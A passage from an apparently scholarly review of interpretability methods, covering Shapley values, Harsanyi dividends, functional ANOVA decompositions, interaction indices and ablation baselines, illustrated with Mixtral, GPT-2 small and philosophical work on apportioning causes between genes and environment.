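Il Idrissi and colleagues, by contrast, would keep completeness and treat the other axioms as optional. The critics disagree about which axiom is indispensable, but none of their objections refutes the theorem. Anyone who accepts completeness, symmetry and Young's condition must also accept the Shapley value. Young's condition is hard to fault if a score is meant to measure a component's contribution, so the case for the Shapley value depends mostly on symmetry.

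### Shapley values for parts of a network

Dixit and colleagues use multi-perturbation Shapley analysis, which averages each unit's marginal contributions over random orderings in which they remove the units one at a time. For Mixtral's experts, they drew 1,000 orderings, and the computation took just under nine days on one GPU. Scores from a sample of orderings are still complete, but they only approximate the equal treatment of orderings that symmetry requires.

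One expert near the start of Mixtral had a very high score on every task. Removing it cut the intact model's average accuracy of 87.8% by 16%, while removing all the other experts in its layer made little difference. The scores also varied by subject. Middle layers mattered a great deal for arithmetic but very little for naming capital cities, which depended most on the first and last layers.

The same researchers trained small networks with 200 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, some with a penalty on large weights and some without. After they removed the 40 highest-scoring neurons, the penalised networks did no better than chance, but the others still got about half the digits right. Removing the 160 lowest-scoring neurons had no effect on the penalised networks and a slight effect on the others. The penalty had evidently made those networks depend on a few neurons, which received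 the highest scores. The size of a neuron's weights would have been a poor substitute for its score, because the two were almost uncorrelated in unpenalised networks with about 50 hidden neurons.

Dixit and colleagues also scored the 1,987 filters of a network that generates faces. Because the output is an image, each filter gets a separate score for every pixel. They grouped filters with similar scores and removed whole groups. Removing one group turned brown hair blond, and removing another turned open smiles into closed ones. Other filters evidently supplied the alternative, which suggests the network has backups of the kind that make credit hard to divide.

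These removals support the scores as a ranking, but they do not show that equal sharing is better than other rules, which could put the same neurons or filters at the top. Dixit and colleagues note that individual scores cannot show whether two neurons are redundant, and they propose analysing pairs in future work.

*Circuit Fingerprints* applies the Shapley value to a much smaller game, between the query, key and value inputs of a single attention head. Three players make only eight sets, few enough to compute the scores exactly. The query's score, for example, is

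⅓ [v(Q) − v(none)] + ⅙ [v(Q,K) − v(K)] + ⅙ [v(Q,V) − v(V)] + ⅓ [v(Q,K,V) − v(K,V)].

The value function measures how far the head's output points in the direction that separates the right answer from the wrong one. The method then uses the three scores as weights when it traces a head's importance back to earlier components.

One test task was to complete sentences such as "After Mary and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a bottle to" with the right name. In GPT-2 small, the query had the largest share in the heads that copy the name to the output, and the key did in heads that steer those heads away from the repeated name. Heads with similar known roles had similar shares, which is some evidence that the split reflects a real difference. However, a head decides where to attend by multiplying queries with keys, so these two inputs necessarily interact, and the shares depend on dividing that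 interaction equally. With only eight values per head, a researcher could also report the interaction itself.

### Symmetry and mechanism

The argument for symmetry is strongest for a single unanimity game. In 3u_AB, swapping A and B changes no measurement, so an unequal split would need a reason from outside the measurements. Il Idrissi and colleagues add that giving all orderings equal probability maximizes entropy, which means it involves the fewest assumptions about the order. The Shapley value is therefore a sensible default for someone who knows only v.

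But having no reason to favour A is not evidence that A did half the work. In the backup case, suppose C sends the signal only when A is off, so the whole signal comes from A in the clean run. If the experimenter lets C react to A's removal, the measurements are the same as if A and C both sent the signal all the time and B needed only one copy. A and C therefore each have a Shapley value of 1.5 under either mechanism. Symmetry treats components fairly given the measurements, but these measurements don't distinguish an active component from a backup.

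Kumar and colleagues give an example in which equal shares are also unhelpful. A model multiplies several independent inputs, each with a mean of zero. If only some of the inputs are known, the expected prediction is zero, so v is zero for every set except the full one, and all inputs get the same score whatever their size. If the inputs are 10 and 0.5, the prediction is 5 and each gets 2.5. Yet raising the smaller input by 1 would add 10 to the prediction, while raising the larger by 1 would add only 0.5. A defender can reply that the prediction needs both inputs equally, since setting either to zero would make the prediction zero. That is a fair answer if we want to know what the prediction depends on, but not if we want to know which input to change.

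Another of their examples has only one input. The model computes 2 − (x − 1)², and x is zero on average with a variance of 1, so the average prediction is 0. For someone with x = 1, the prediction is 2 and x gets a score of 2. This prediction is the model's maximum, so raising x would lower it, although the positive score may suggest the opposite. With one input there is nothing to divide, and every complete rule gives the same score, so the example counts against reading any complete score as advice, not against the Shapley value in particular. Such misreading is still a practical danger. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and others in which many data scientists misunderstood Shapley-based scores and still used them to judge whether a model was ready for use.

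Kumar and colleagues' objection based on how people explain events is weaker. They borrow a case in which a beetle grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has at least one of two mutations. People prefer to cite the temperature, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. Kumar and colleagues find this preference at odds with splitting the result additively. But the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation, so the necessary cause does get the largest share, although the values do not show why.

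### What the axioms leave open

The axioms all concern the step from v to the scores. Il Idrissi and colleagues conclude that the axioms justify a way of aggregating measurements but give no guidance on what to measure. In one of their examples, a model computes x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ from two correlated inputs. If v is the average prediction given the known inputs, then for x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the Shapley values are 3.75 and 0.75. Another value function, which corrects for the correlation, gives 3 and 2. (The totals differ by 0.5 because the first pair is measured from the average prediction.) Each pair satisfies all four axioms for its own v.

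Kumar and colleagues find serious faults in both of the usual value functions for input features. The first fills in the unknown inputs with values that tend to accompany the known ones, and it can credit a feature that the model ignores. The second fills them in without regard to the known ones, so it tests the model on impossible inputs. For instance, if a third feature is always the product of the first two, most of the combinations it tests could never occur. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on unrealistic ones, so the scores made the models look fair.

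Scores for network components have a similar problem. Every position in an ordering is equally likely, so half the weight in an expert's score in Mixtral falls on states where more than half of the other experts are off. Mixtral did so badly without its top 40 experts that it probably barely worked in many of these states. An expert's marginal contribution there is poor evidence about its role in the intact model.

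*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) makes a stronger claim about functions whose inputs and output are either true or false. It calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one irreducible explanation, which is a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction but would not if any of them were removed. It proves that for functions with any number of variables, irrelevant features can get higher Shapley values than relevant ones. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the scores to find the reasons for a prediction, but it can be fixed without changing the axioms, by defining v(S) as 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 if they do not. Every irrelevant feature is then a null player, so its Shapley value is zero.

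### Cutting and copying components

The axioms also assume a fixed list of components. If a researcher treats B in the two-component example as two halves, B₁ and B₂, which work only together, the network and its total effect of 6 stay the same. The dividends are still 2, 1 and 3, but B₁ and B₂ now share the 1, and A, B₁ and B₂ share the 3. A gets 2 + 3/3 = 3 instead of 3.5. Each half of B gets 1/2 + 3/3 = 1.5, so B's total rises from 2.5 to 3. If the researcher divided B into more parts that all needed each other, A's score would keep falling towards 2, its first-in effect.

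Whether splitting B changes A's score depends on how the halves combine. If each half contributed half of B's effect independently of the other, A's score would stay at 3.5. A's score can therefore depend on the internal organisation of B, even if A's own contributions with B intact and with B absent stay the same. Researchers regularly decide how finely to divide a network, since they can treat an MLP layer as one component or as thousands of neurons, and an attention head as one component or as three channels. Fixed weights that count each half of B half as much as A would return A's score to 3.5, but the researcher would then give up symmetry and have to justify the weights.

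Kumar and colleagues raise the same problem for duplicated features. Let C be an exact copy of B, so that either is enough and having both adds nothing. A now joins after at least one copy in two thirds of the orderings, instead of after B in half of them. Its score is

⅓ × 2 + ⅔ × 5 = 4,

and B and C get 1 each. Copying B therefore raises A's score, whereas cutting it in half lowers it. Kumar and colleagues point out that if B is a protected characteristic and C a harmless-looking feature that always matches it, two fairness audits of what is effectively the same model could reach different figures, depending on whether they list C.

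Kumar and colleagues mention the asymmetric Shapley values of Frye and colleagues as a remedy. If C is known to be an effect of B, only orderings in which B comes before C are allowed, and C's score drops to zero. Kumar and colleagues state that A and B then get back the scores they had without C, but this holds only for some choices of probabilities for the orderings. Three orderings are allowed, and A comes after B in two of them. If all three are equally likely, A still gets 4 and B gets 2. To restore 3.5 and 2.5, the researcher has to give the ordering that starts with A a probability of one half.

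Cutting B in half changes the scores but not the sizes of the dividends. A still adds 2 on its own, B still adds 1, and the two together still add a further 3. Only the number of components sharing that 3 changes, which is a reason to consider reporting it undivided.

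## Reporting interactions undivided: the functional ANOVA

A researcher who reports the joint 3 in the two-component example as a separate number does not have to decide how to divide it, and her readers know that it exists. A single score per component can hide an interaction. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, give the example of a model that computes x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ from two inputs with mean zero, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.3. Their value function fills in unknown inputs without regard to the known ones. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.7, the Shapley value of x₁ is then zero, the sum of 0.4 for x₁ alone and −0.4 for its half of an interaction of −0.8. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell whether these effects cancel or the model ignores x₁.

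The usual way to report effects and interactions separately is the functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance), which goes back to work by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding in 1948. It writes a function f of several variables as a sum of terms, one for each set of variables:

f(x) = f_∅ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

Here f_∅ is a constant, each fᵢ is the effect of a single variable (its main effect), and the remaining terms are interactions. The variables can be a model's input features, or bits that record whether each network component is clean (1) or at baseline (0). With bits, v(S) is the value of f when the bits in S are 1 and the rest are 0.

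### One function, several readings

The sum alone does not determine its terms. The interaction f₁₂ may depend on x₁ in any way, so we can add any function of x₁ to f₁ and subtract it from f₁₂ without changing a single prediction. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show that this freedom permits contradictory readings of the same function. An AND gate on two bits, for example, can be written in three ways:

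x₁ AND x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ OR x₂) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½(x₁ XOR x₂)

where XOR is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1. The three expressions agree on all four inputs, but someone who looks only at the interaction term finds an AND, an OR or an XOR.

Continuous variables have the same problem. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ seems to have two main effects and an interaction. It also equals (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1, which has an interaction and no main effects.

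### Conditions that fix the terms

To determine the terms, the researcher chooses a reference distribution, which assigns a probability to each combination of values. She requires every term except the constant to average to zero over any one of its variables while the others stay fixed. An interaction term can then no longer include an effect of x₁ alone, because that effect would remain after averaging over x₂. Equivalently, each term must be orthogonal to every function of fewer of its variables, meaning their product averages to zero.

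If the variables are independent, these conditions lead to an explicit formula. Averaging f over everything leaves only the constant, and averaging over everything except x₁ leaves the constant plus f₁. With E for an average over the reference distribution,

f_∅ = E[f]

f₁ = E[f | x₁] − E[f]

f₁₂ = E[f | x₁, x₂] − E[f | x₁] − E[f | x₂] + E[f]

and so on for larger sets, with the same alternating signs as in the formula for Harsanyi dividends. Independence also makes all the terms orthogonal to each other, so their variances add up to the variance of f.

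The AND gate is f = x₁x₂. If its two input bits are independent and each is 1 half the time, its average output is 1/4. When x₁ = 1, the average is 1/2, so f₁ = 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. Likewise, f₂ = 1/4 when x₂ = 1. At the input (1,1), the interaction is 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/4 = 1/4. The overall average, the two individual effects and the interaction are each 1/4 at this input, and they sum to the output of 1.

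### Purifying fitted models

Lengerich and colleagues propose an algorithm that turns any decomposition into the functional ANOVA if the model's output is constant within boxes, as it is for decision trees. For the AND gate, the algorithm could start with an interaction table that is 1 at (1,1) and 0 elsewhere. The row for x₁ = 1 averages 1/2, so the algorithm subtracts 1/2 from that row and adds it to the main effect of x₁. The columns now average −1/4 and 1/4, and the algorithm moves these amounts to the main effect of x₂. The remaining interaction is 1/4 where the bits agree and −1/4 where they differ. Finally, the algorithm moves the averages of the main effects to the constant.

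Purifying an OR gate leaves the same interaction as purifying an AND gate, but with the signs reversed. Each purified gate is an XOR pattern plus main effects. If all input combinations have equal weight, the algorithm needs only one pass; otherwise, it repeats the pass. For larger models, it starts with interactions among the largest sets of inputs and works down to smaller sets.

Purification changed the apparent meaning of several fitted models. In a model of California house prices, the interaction between latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean before purification. This was an artefact of main effects from the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas that had ended up in the interaction, and it disappeared when the algorithm moved them out. In a model of deaths in intensive care, the effect of blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, changed considerably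 because this variable took part in many interactions. Some models needed less correction, such as one whose training procedure fits main effects before interactions, where the effect of age hardly changed.

The same ambiguity can distort experiments on interactions. Lengerich and colleagues re-examined a study by Wright and others, who had simulated the joint effects of two genetic variants and concluded that random forests (averages of many decision trees) are poor at finding interactions. The simulations included cases labelled "interaction only", "redundant" and "synergistic". After purification, the interaction was equally strong in every case that had one, but the main effects were three times as strong in the synergistic case as in the interaction-only case. Lengerich and colleagues therefore gave the results a more favourable reading, in which the forests found equally strong interactions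 more readily when the variables had strong main effects.

All these corrections leave the model's predictions unchanged, and they cannot show that the purified terms correspond to separate mechanisms inside the model. For example, an AND gate has main effects of 1/4 under the uniform reference, although neither bit affects the output unless the other is 1.

### The reference distribution

The values of 1/4 depend on how often each bit is 1. If the two bits are independent and each is 1 with probability p, the terms at (1,1) are p² for the constant, p(1 − p) for each bit and (1 − p)² for the interaction.

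| Probability that a bit is 1 | Constant | x₁ | x₂ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The first row puts all the weight on the baseline (0,0) and gives the Harsanyi dividends of the AND gate. With this weighting, averaging over a variable means setting it to its baseline value, so the zero-mean condition requires each term to be zero whenever one of its variables is at baseline. The Harsanyi decomposition and the functional ANOVA for independent variables are therefore the same construction with different reference distributions.

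*Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) studies the version with a single baseline for continuous inputs and calls its terms synergy functions. With a baseline of zero, the synergy functions of a + bx₁² + c sin x₂ + dx₁x₂² are its four summands. The paper proves that synergy functions give the only decomposition into terms for all sets of variables that meets four conditions: (1) it is complete; (2) a set containing a variable without effect has no interaction; (3) a set's interaction is zero if the function stays constant whenever every variable outside the set is at baseline; and (4) adding a function with no interaction for some set leaves that set's interaction unchanged. The theorem takes the baseline as given, and the paper assumes that it represents the absence of each feature.

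A reference distribution amounts to a mixture of baselines. For the AND gate at (1,1), the baseline (0,0) assigns the whole output of 1 to the interaction. The baseline (0,1) assigns it to x₁, because x₂ is already on, and (1,0) assigns it to x₂. The baseline (1,1) assigns it to the constant. Averaging these four decompositions gives 1/4 for every term. Shapley values average in the same way. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, show that the scores for several baselines are the average of the scores for each one. (SHAP is a widely used method that applies the Shapley value to input features.)

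Someone who reports interactions undivided therefore doesn't have to choose how to share them, but still has to choose a reference. In the two-component example, the interaction between A and B is 3 when measured from the baseline run and 0.75 when all four on/off states have equal weight. Lengerich and colleagues also found, in models of COMPAS, a system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, that the strength of the main effects varied substantially depending on whether they weighted all combinations of features equally, by their frequency in the data, or by a blend of the two.

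They argue that the correct reference is the true distribution of the data, which researchers can only estimate. This is reasonable for input features if the question is how a model behaves on the inputs it receives. It helps less with components that a researcher switches on and off, because in ordinary use they are all on. A distribution that matched ordinary use would put all its weight on the clean run, so the decomposition would assign the whole clean output to the constant. Herren and colleagues leave the choice of reference to the user, and for components there is little alternative.

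Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale of the output, as it did for logits and probabilities. Lengerich and colleagues note that x₁x₂ contains an interaction, but its logarithm, log x₁ + log x₂, does not.

### When the variables depend on each other

A researcher who sets the on/off bits can make them independent, but input features often occur together. Suppose each of two bits is 1 half the time, they agree 90% of the time, and a model returns x₁ and ignores x₂. Knowing that x₂ = 1 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9, so the formula for independent variables gives x₂ a term of 0.4 at (1,1) and adds an interaction of −0.4 that cancels it. The terms still sum to the output, but these two come from the correlation between the bits in the data, not from the model. Herren and colleagues write that the Harsanyi decomposition always holds, but its terms are functional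 ANOVA effects only if the variables are independent. They add that earlier versions of their paper had not made this clear.

In 2007 Giles Hooker proposed a generalized functional ANOVA for dependent variables. It chooses the terms whose sum has the smallest squared error, weighted by how likely each input is, and requires each term to be orthogonal to every function of only some of its variables. This is the earlier orthogonality condition, now called hierarchical because it applies only when one term's variables include all of the other's, which excludes pairs such as f₁ and f₂. For the model that returns x₁, Hooker's version correctly sets the x₂ term and the interaction term to zero.

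Hiabu and colleagues instead require that when f is averaged over a set of variables without regard to the others, the terms that involve any of those variables together average to zero. Their terms lead to the version of SHAP that also fills in unknown inputs without regard to the known ones. A user can remove the direct and indirect influence of a protected characteristic such as gender by dropping every term that contains it, provided that the characteristic is a cause of the other features and not an effect of them. But this averaging includes the impossible inputs that Kumar and colleagues objected to, so two models that agree on all realistic inputs can get different terms.

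These methods disagree even about an AND gate. The table gives the terms at (1,1) when the bits agree 90% of the time.

| Method | Constant | x₁ | x₂ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula for independent variables | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.35 |
| Hiabu and colleagues | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Hooker's generalized version | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Splitting each interaction equally gives each bit a score of 0.275 in every row, because the two bits are symmetric and the total is the same. The interactions themselves differ in sign and size, ranging from −0.35 to 0.45 for the same function and data. An advocate of undivided reports could say that the scores leave out this important difference, but the variation also means that a report can hardly present the interaction as simply a fact about the model.

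Hooker's version arguably isolates the interaction best, since no effect of a single variable can contribute to it. But it again leaves some variance that belongs to no single term. The variance of the AND gate's output is 0.2475, of which each main effect contributes 0.0625 and the interaction contributes 0.0225. The remaining 0.1, about 40% of the total, arises because the two main effects tend to rise and fall together.

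Until recently nobody had an explicit formula for Hooker's terms. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) provides one for variables with a finite number of categories. The method builds the terms from patterns of plus and minus signs, divides each pattern by the probability of the values it involves, and finds the coefficients by solving a system of linear equations. For two bits, the interaction is c/p when the bits agree and −c/p when they differ, where c is a constant and p is now the probability of that combination. In the AND example, the interaction is 0.05 for the two common combinations and −0.45 for the two rare ones, where it is larger in magnitude because the main effects fit those inputs badly.

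The solution is unique only if every combination of categories can occur. If the two bits always agree, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ are the same function on all possible inputs, and Ferrere and colleagues call the choice between crediting x₁ and x₂ arbitrary. Most combinations are usually missing from real data. Their algorithm then considers small sets of variables first and adds a term only if the existing terms cannot reproduce it. On a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms with 22 features, main effects were enough to reproduce a classifier's outputs almost perfectly. For a network that classified poker hands, main effects explained only 0.3% of the variance, as expected when the value of a card depends on the others. The mushroom classifier may still contain interactions that the missing combinations would have revealed.

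In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) extend the construction to continuous variables by replacing the sign patterns with polynomials. They prove that the terms are unique and stable if the inputs lie in a bounded box and their probability density stays between two positive constants throughout it. This condition again rules out distributions in which some combinations of input values never occur.

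### From scores to terms and back

Every set of Shapley values also comes from a functional decomposition. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) proves a one-to-one correspondence between decompositions and value functions, provided that v(S) depends only on the values of the variables in S and equals f when S contains all of them. The dividend formula gives the terms of the decomposition from the value function, and adding up all terms whose variables lie in S gives back v(S). As with dividends, sharing each term equally among its variables gives the Shapley values.

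The rows of the last table therefore correspond to three value functions, and choosing among them amounts to deciding what a missing variable means. Computing exact Shapley values already requires all the measurements needed for an undivided report. The Shapley values alone don't determine the terms, because many different functions have the same values. The exception is a model without interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg show that its Shapley values equal its main effects if the variables are independent or if missing variables are filled in without regard to the known ones.

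They also compared how much interaction different kinds of model contain. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a case by looking up the most similar examples, had very high interaction, even though it tended to be less accurate than a model with main effects only. Its procedure takes one sentence to explain, so an undivided report can be a long and unhelpful description of a simple procedure.

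High-order interactions are also hard to measure when v is an average over samples. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on checkerboard functions, which consist of a single interaction among a chosen number of variables. With enough samples, they could estimate a three-way interaction precisely. Even with a million samples, they could detect a seven-way interaction but not estimate it precisely. Using too few samples produced spurious lower-order effects.

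### Stopping at pairs

Researchers soon have to leave some terms out because there are so many. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Individual scores can require far fewer measurements. If there are no interactions beyond pairs, a component's first-in effect omits its pair interactions and its last-in effect includes them in full, so the average of the two is its Shapley value. Herren and colleagues make a similar observation about the sampling method in SHAP, which starts with these measurements. For GPT-2 small, this takes 288 measurements besides the clean and baseline runs, while listing all pair interactions takes more than 10,000.

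A researcher who reports only single components and pairs, but wants the numbers to sum to the total effect, has to put the larger interactions somewhere. Consider an AND gate with three inputs, whose only dividend is 1 for all three together. Three published methods, known as interaction indices, distribute it as follows:

| Index, stopped at pairs | Each single input | Each pair |
|---|---|---|
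| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/3 |
| Recursive Shapley | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| n-Shapley | −1/6 | 1/2 |

Each row sums to 1 over three inputs and three pairs. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe the first two methods. Shapley–Taylor shares the interaction equally among the largest sets reported, which here are the pairs. Recursive Shapley divides the 1 into three equal scores, then divides each score into three equal parts. Each input receives one of the nine parts, and each pair receives two. Bordt and von Luxburg introduced n-Shapley, which starts from the average interaction of a pair. Two inputs have an interaction of 0 when the third is off and 1 when it is on, so the average is 1/2. The three pairs therefore sum to 3/2, and negative scores for the single inputs bring the total back to 1.

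The choice can change a single component's score. In the backup case, where A and C supply the same signal and B uses it, B does nothing on its own, and the three-way dividend is −3. Shapley–Taylor gives B an individual score of 0 and its pair with A a score of 2. n-Shapley gives 0.5 and 1.5 instead. A reader might take the 0.5 for an effect that B has alone, but it comes from the three-way interaction.

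Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that how a linear index distributes synergies determines it completely. Completeness, linearity and the rule for variables without effect do not determine this distribution, so each method needs a further condition. Shapley–Taylor, for instance, requires that interactions among too many variables for the report go only to the largest sets the report includes. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn conclude that researchers have to specify what they want an index to do before they can choose one.

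Their framework also covers methods that use more than on/off measurements. One example is the function x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, with a baseline of zero and both inputs equal to 2. The Shapley value gives each input half of the output. Integrated gradients, a method that averages the function's slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input, gives x₁ a share of 100/101 and x₂ a share of 1/101, in proportion to their exponents. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find this split much more equitable. It uses information about how the output responds to each input between the baseline and the final values, but the earlier defence of equal shares for a product still applies, because the output is zero if either input is zero.

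A researcher can avoid dividing interactions of any order among their components by leaving out the larger interactions and reporting the size of the remainder. Herren and colleagues adapt a search by Hooker that adds terms, smallest sets first, until they account for a chosen proportion of the variance. If the search does not stop early, the user learns that scores based on a few small sets are unreliable. The size of the remainder also depends on the reference. For an AND gate whose three independent input bits are each 1 half the time, single bits and pairs account for 6/7 of the variance, but with a baseline of zeros they account for none of the output.

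## Contribution relative to a stated baseline

Dividends, Shapley values and functional ANOVA terms all depend on the researcher's choice of baseline or reference distribution. One response is to include the baseline in the question. On this view, if A interacts with other causes, we can say what difference A made compared with a specified alternative, but not how much A contributed. Philosophers and biologists developed this argument in a dispute over genes and environment, and it applies to networks with few changes.

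### Two questions about causes

*Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober 2010, first published in 1988) starts with a particle that gravity and electricity both accelerate. Newton's law gives the gravitational force and Coulomb's law the electrical force. Suppose gravity alone would produce an acceleration of 2 and electricity alone an acceleration of 3 in the same direction, so the particle accelerates at 5. Gravity then contributed 2, and the difference it made is also 2, because without it the acceleration would be 3 instead of 5.

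Forces on a particle add, so the effect a force would have alone is the same as the difference it makes when the other forces are present. Genes and environment do not combine this way. Neither produces a plant of any height without the other, so there is no height that the genes would have produced alone. We can still ask what difference the plant's genes made compared with other genes in the same soil, and that question has an answer.

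Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 article, makes a similar point about building a wall. If two men lay bricks, we can count how many each has laid. But if one man prepares the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we cannot determine who contributed more by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks. Lewontin considers it impossible to assign quantities to interacting causes of a single event. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, nevertheless propose a way to divide responsibility for an outcome that has already occurred.

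Geneticists had turned from individuals to populations and asked how much of the variation in a trait comes from variation in genes. Lewontin objects that this is a different question from the one about individuals, and that its answer holds only for the population studied. He prefers the norm of reaction, a table or graph that gives the trait for every combination of genotype and environment. Suppose one genotype does better in the cold and another in the heat, and they are equal on average over all temperatures. A population that lives mostly in the cold will show a strong effect of genes, although neither genotype is better overall. Holding the environment constant can even increase the total variation, if the genotypes differ more than usual in that environment.

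Lewontin allows one exception, when the effects of genes and environment simply add. The differences between genotypes are then the same in every environment, and the composition of the population no longer matters. Norms of reaction are hard to obtain, but he plots one set for the survival of fruit fly larvae at three temperatures, and many of the lines cross. The table of v(S), extended to every baseline a researcher might use, is the equivalent of a norm of reaction for a network.

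### Corn plants and their alternatives

*Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (Northcott, 2006) adapts Sober's corn example and gives fictional heights in centimetres for three strains and three fertilisers.

| Strain | SuperGro | FastGro | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | 145 | 115 | 85 |
| Normal | 140 | 110 | 80 |
| Cheap | 135 | 105 | 75 |

An analysis of variance compares the averages of the rows and of the columns. Its measure of variation, the sum of squares, is 150 for strains and 5,400 for fertilisers, so fertiliser matters far more by this measure. However, both figures depend on what the farmer plants and how she fertilises it. Genes account for none of the variation if she sows only the Expensive strain, and fertiliser accounts for none if she uses SuperGro everywhere. Corn responds to genes and fertiliser in the same way in both fields. Sober therefore accepts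 that genes can be a cause of height even where their measured magnitude is zero.

Sober concludes that different sciences apportion responsibility in different ways. Northcott disagrees and proposes one formula for both physics and biology. In this formula, a cause's contribution is the effect with the cause present minus the effect with a stated alternative in its place, with background conditions kept as constant as possible. He applies it to one plant of the Expensive strain that received the fertiliser SuperGro and grew to 145 cm. The genes made a difference of 145 cm if the alternative is a set of genes that cannot produce a plant, and so did the environment if the alternative is one where nothing grows, such as interstellar space. Compared with the average of the other two strains, however, the Expensive genes made a difference of 7.5 cm, and compared with the average of the other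 two fertilisers, SuperGro made a difference of 45 cm.

Whether genes and environment interact in this example also depends on the alternatives they are compared with. If the alternatives are genes and environments that produce nothing, genes and environment form an AND gate, so the whole 145 cm is an interaction and the two last-in effects sum to 290 cm. If the alternatives are the averages of the other strains and fertilisers, the baseline height is 92.5 cm. The Expensive strain then adds 7.5 cm and SuperGro adds 45 cm. Together they add 52.5 cm, which is the sum of their separate effects, so there is no surplus to divide. Changing the baseline can therefore remove the problem of division, but only by changing what the researcher is explaining.

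Northcott's second example shows why the background matters. A farmer has an old greenhouse and an old strain, and can afford to replace only one.

| | Old greenhouse | New greenhouse |
|---|---|---|
| Old strain | 4 | 6 |
| New strain | 8 | 2 |

She cannot afford both changes. The new strain would raise her yield by 4 and the new greenhouse would raise it by 2, so she should buy the strain. Yet an analysis of variance gives the strain a main effect of zero, because both strains have an average yield of 5 across the two greenhouses. Northcott attributes this to the bottom-right cell, the yield with both changes, which is irrelevant to her choice. His criticism is a little unfair, since a full analysis would also report an interaction that accounts for 16 of the total sum of squares of 20, and few readers would then trust the main effects alone. The Shapley value has the same problem. For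 the change from both old to both new, it gives the greenhouse −2 and the strain 0, because it averages the strain's gain of 4 in the old greenhouse with its loss of 4 in the new one.

Northcott also discusses a story of Sober's in which Holmes shoots Moriarty dead, but Watson would have fired if Holmes had not. Holmes's shot made the full difference to whether Moriarty died if the baseline is that nobody fires, but none if the baseline is that Watson fires instead. A researcher who ablates a head that has a backup faces the same choice of baseline. Holding the backup at its clean activation corresponds to nobody firing, and letting it respond corresponds to Watson firing. A stated baseline therefore has to specify what the other components do, as well as what replaces the ablated one.

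### What replaces an activation

Researchers have several replacements to choose from, and each corresponds to a different question.

| Ablation | Replacement | Question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | What if the component added nothing to the stream? | Later layers may have no sensible response to zeros |
| Mean | The average activation over a dataset | What if the component gave its average response to every input? | The average may be unlike any real activation |
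| Resample | The activation from a randomly chosen input | What if the component had responded to some other input? | The activation may contradict the other components |
| Counterfactual | The activation from a matched prompt | What if a particular detail of the prompt had been different? | Many tasks have no suitable matched prompt |
| Optimal | The constant that gives the lowest average loss | How well could the model do without this component's information about the input? | The constant may bring unused mechanisms into play |

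Zero and mean ablation correspond to changes an engineer might actually make to shrink a model. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, cut components out of GPT-2 small while preserving its performance on one task. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so setting that output to zero has the same effect as deleting the component, and mean ablation has the same effect as replacing it with a fixed vector. If the engineer is going to delete the component, zero is the right baseline, even if it gives the later layers unusual inputs.

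Strange activations are a more serious problem for someone who wants to understand the intact model. Suppose a component writes +1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one. Its average over a balanced dataset is 0, a value it never takes, and a later layer could respond to 0 in a way that has nothing to do with singular or plural. Resampling avoids this by using only real activations, but it can insert a plural signal when all the other components are registering a singular subject.

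Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that replacing a component's value nearly always puts a network into a state it would never reach on its own, because the values of its components almost determine one another. They therefore examine how the replacement damages later computation, and distinguish deletion, which removes information about the input, from spoofing, which inserts misleading information. Spoofing may make the model treat the input as a different one or leave its later activations incoherent.

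One example is a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, a sensible model would give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of about 0.69. If the researcher instead inserts the component's activation from the other input, the model is certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite. Deleting the component's information causes only the first of these losses.

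A counterfactual prompt limits spoofing by keeping most of the input the same. When the task is to complete a sentence with the right name, researchers replace the names with other names. For sentences such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", they change the first year to one that ends in 01, so that almost any completion is valid. Li and Janson note that researchers must design such pairs for each task, and that the replacement may still carry useful information because the two prompts share so much. Averages can also leak information. Some prompts in their name dataset were longer than others, so the "average" activation at the last position of the longest prompt would have come from that prompt alone. They averaged over all the later positions to prevent this.

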